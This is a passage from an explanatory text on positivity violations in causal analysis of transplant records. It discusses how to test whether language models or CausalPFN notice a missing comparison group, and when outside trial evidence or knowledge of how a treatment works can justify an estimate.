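A language model can also carry out the analysis by writing and running statistical code. Common methods return an estimate for the altered transplant records without an error message, so code that runs correctly doesn't show that the model detected the missing comparison group.

Scores on datasets with good overlap can't show whether a learned model would detect a missing comparison group. A suitable test would give the model two versions of the same table, one complete and one with an empty stratum, and ask for the average effect in the whole population. The model should estimate this effect from the complete table. For the other table, it should identify which patients lack a comparison group and report a range, an effect for a narrower population, or an estimate with its assumption stated. The test needs the complete table because a model that warns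 about positivity in every analysis would otherwise pass.

The gap should also appear only when covariates are combined, as with the 15 people with V = 0 and W = 0, so that a quick look at each column does not reveal it. The test could vary whether the prompt mentions positivity, because a model may be able to define the condition and still not check it when asked only for an effect.

### When outside knowledge can fill the gap

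The argument against learned models applies to what they can extract from the incomplete records, but a model may have other information. A language model's training text could include a report of a trial that left some critical heart patients without a transplant, and the result of that trial is evidence about x. Using it is no less legitimate than asking an experienced doctor. CausalPFN has no such evidence, because its training on artificial worlds covers how tables of data tend to behave and includes nothing about failing hearts.

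Knowing how a treatment works can also help. Codeine relieves pain mainly after a liver enzyme turns it into morphine. If a hospital never gave codeine to people who lack a working version of that enzyme, an analyst could still predict that the drug would do little for their pain. That prediction relies on direct experiments on the enzyme, and the analyst could infer much less about side effects this way.

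To use a trial's death rate for x, the analyst must assume that untreated critical patients in the trial had the same average risk of death as the hospital's critical patients would have had without a transplant. If this assumption is wrong, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign. Suppose a trial followed 1,000 untreated critical patients and 70% of them died. Putting x = 0.70 into the formula gives an average effect of −0.02, so transplants prevent slightly more deaths than they cause. But if general care has improved since the trial and the hospital's patients would have had only a 60% risk without a transplant, the effect is +0.04, a net increase in deaths.

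The hospital can partly check this by comparing untreated non-critical patients, if both sources include them. Their risk at the hospital is 25%. If the trial found 40% for similar patients, its figure for critical patients is probably too high for the hospital as well. A match would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the critical patients are comparable.

A language model's answer deserves trust only if someone can check its basis. The model should name the trial or mechanism behind the answer, and the analyst should confirm that the source exists, included the right kind of patients and measured the same outcome. Without a source, a prediction of 70% could come from relevant research or be a guess, and the analyst can't tell which from the hospital's own records.

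A record of successful predictions about missing groups would also help. Researchers could hide all the untreated patients in strata that do have some, ask the model to predict their outcomes, and compare its predictions with the hidden records, which must not have been in its training data. Even good results would leave some doubt about strata that really have no untreated patients, since doctors may have treated everyone there because those patients were unusual. Correctly predicting the results of a randomised trial in such a stratum before they are reported would be stronger evidence.
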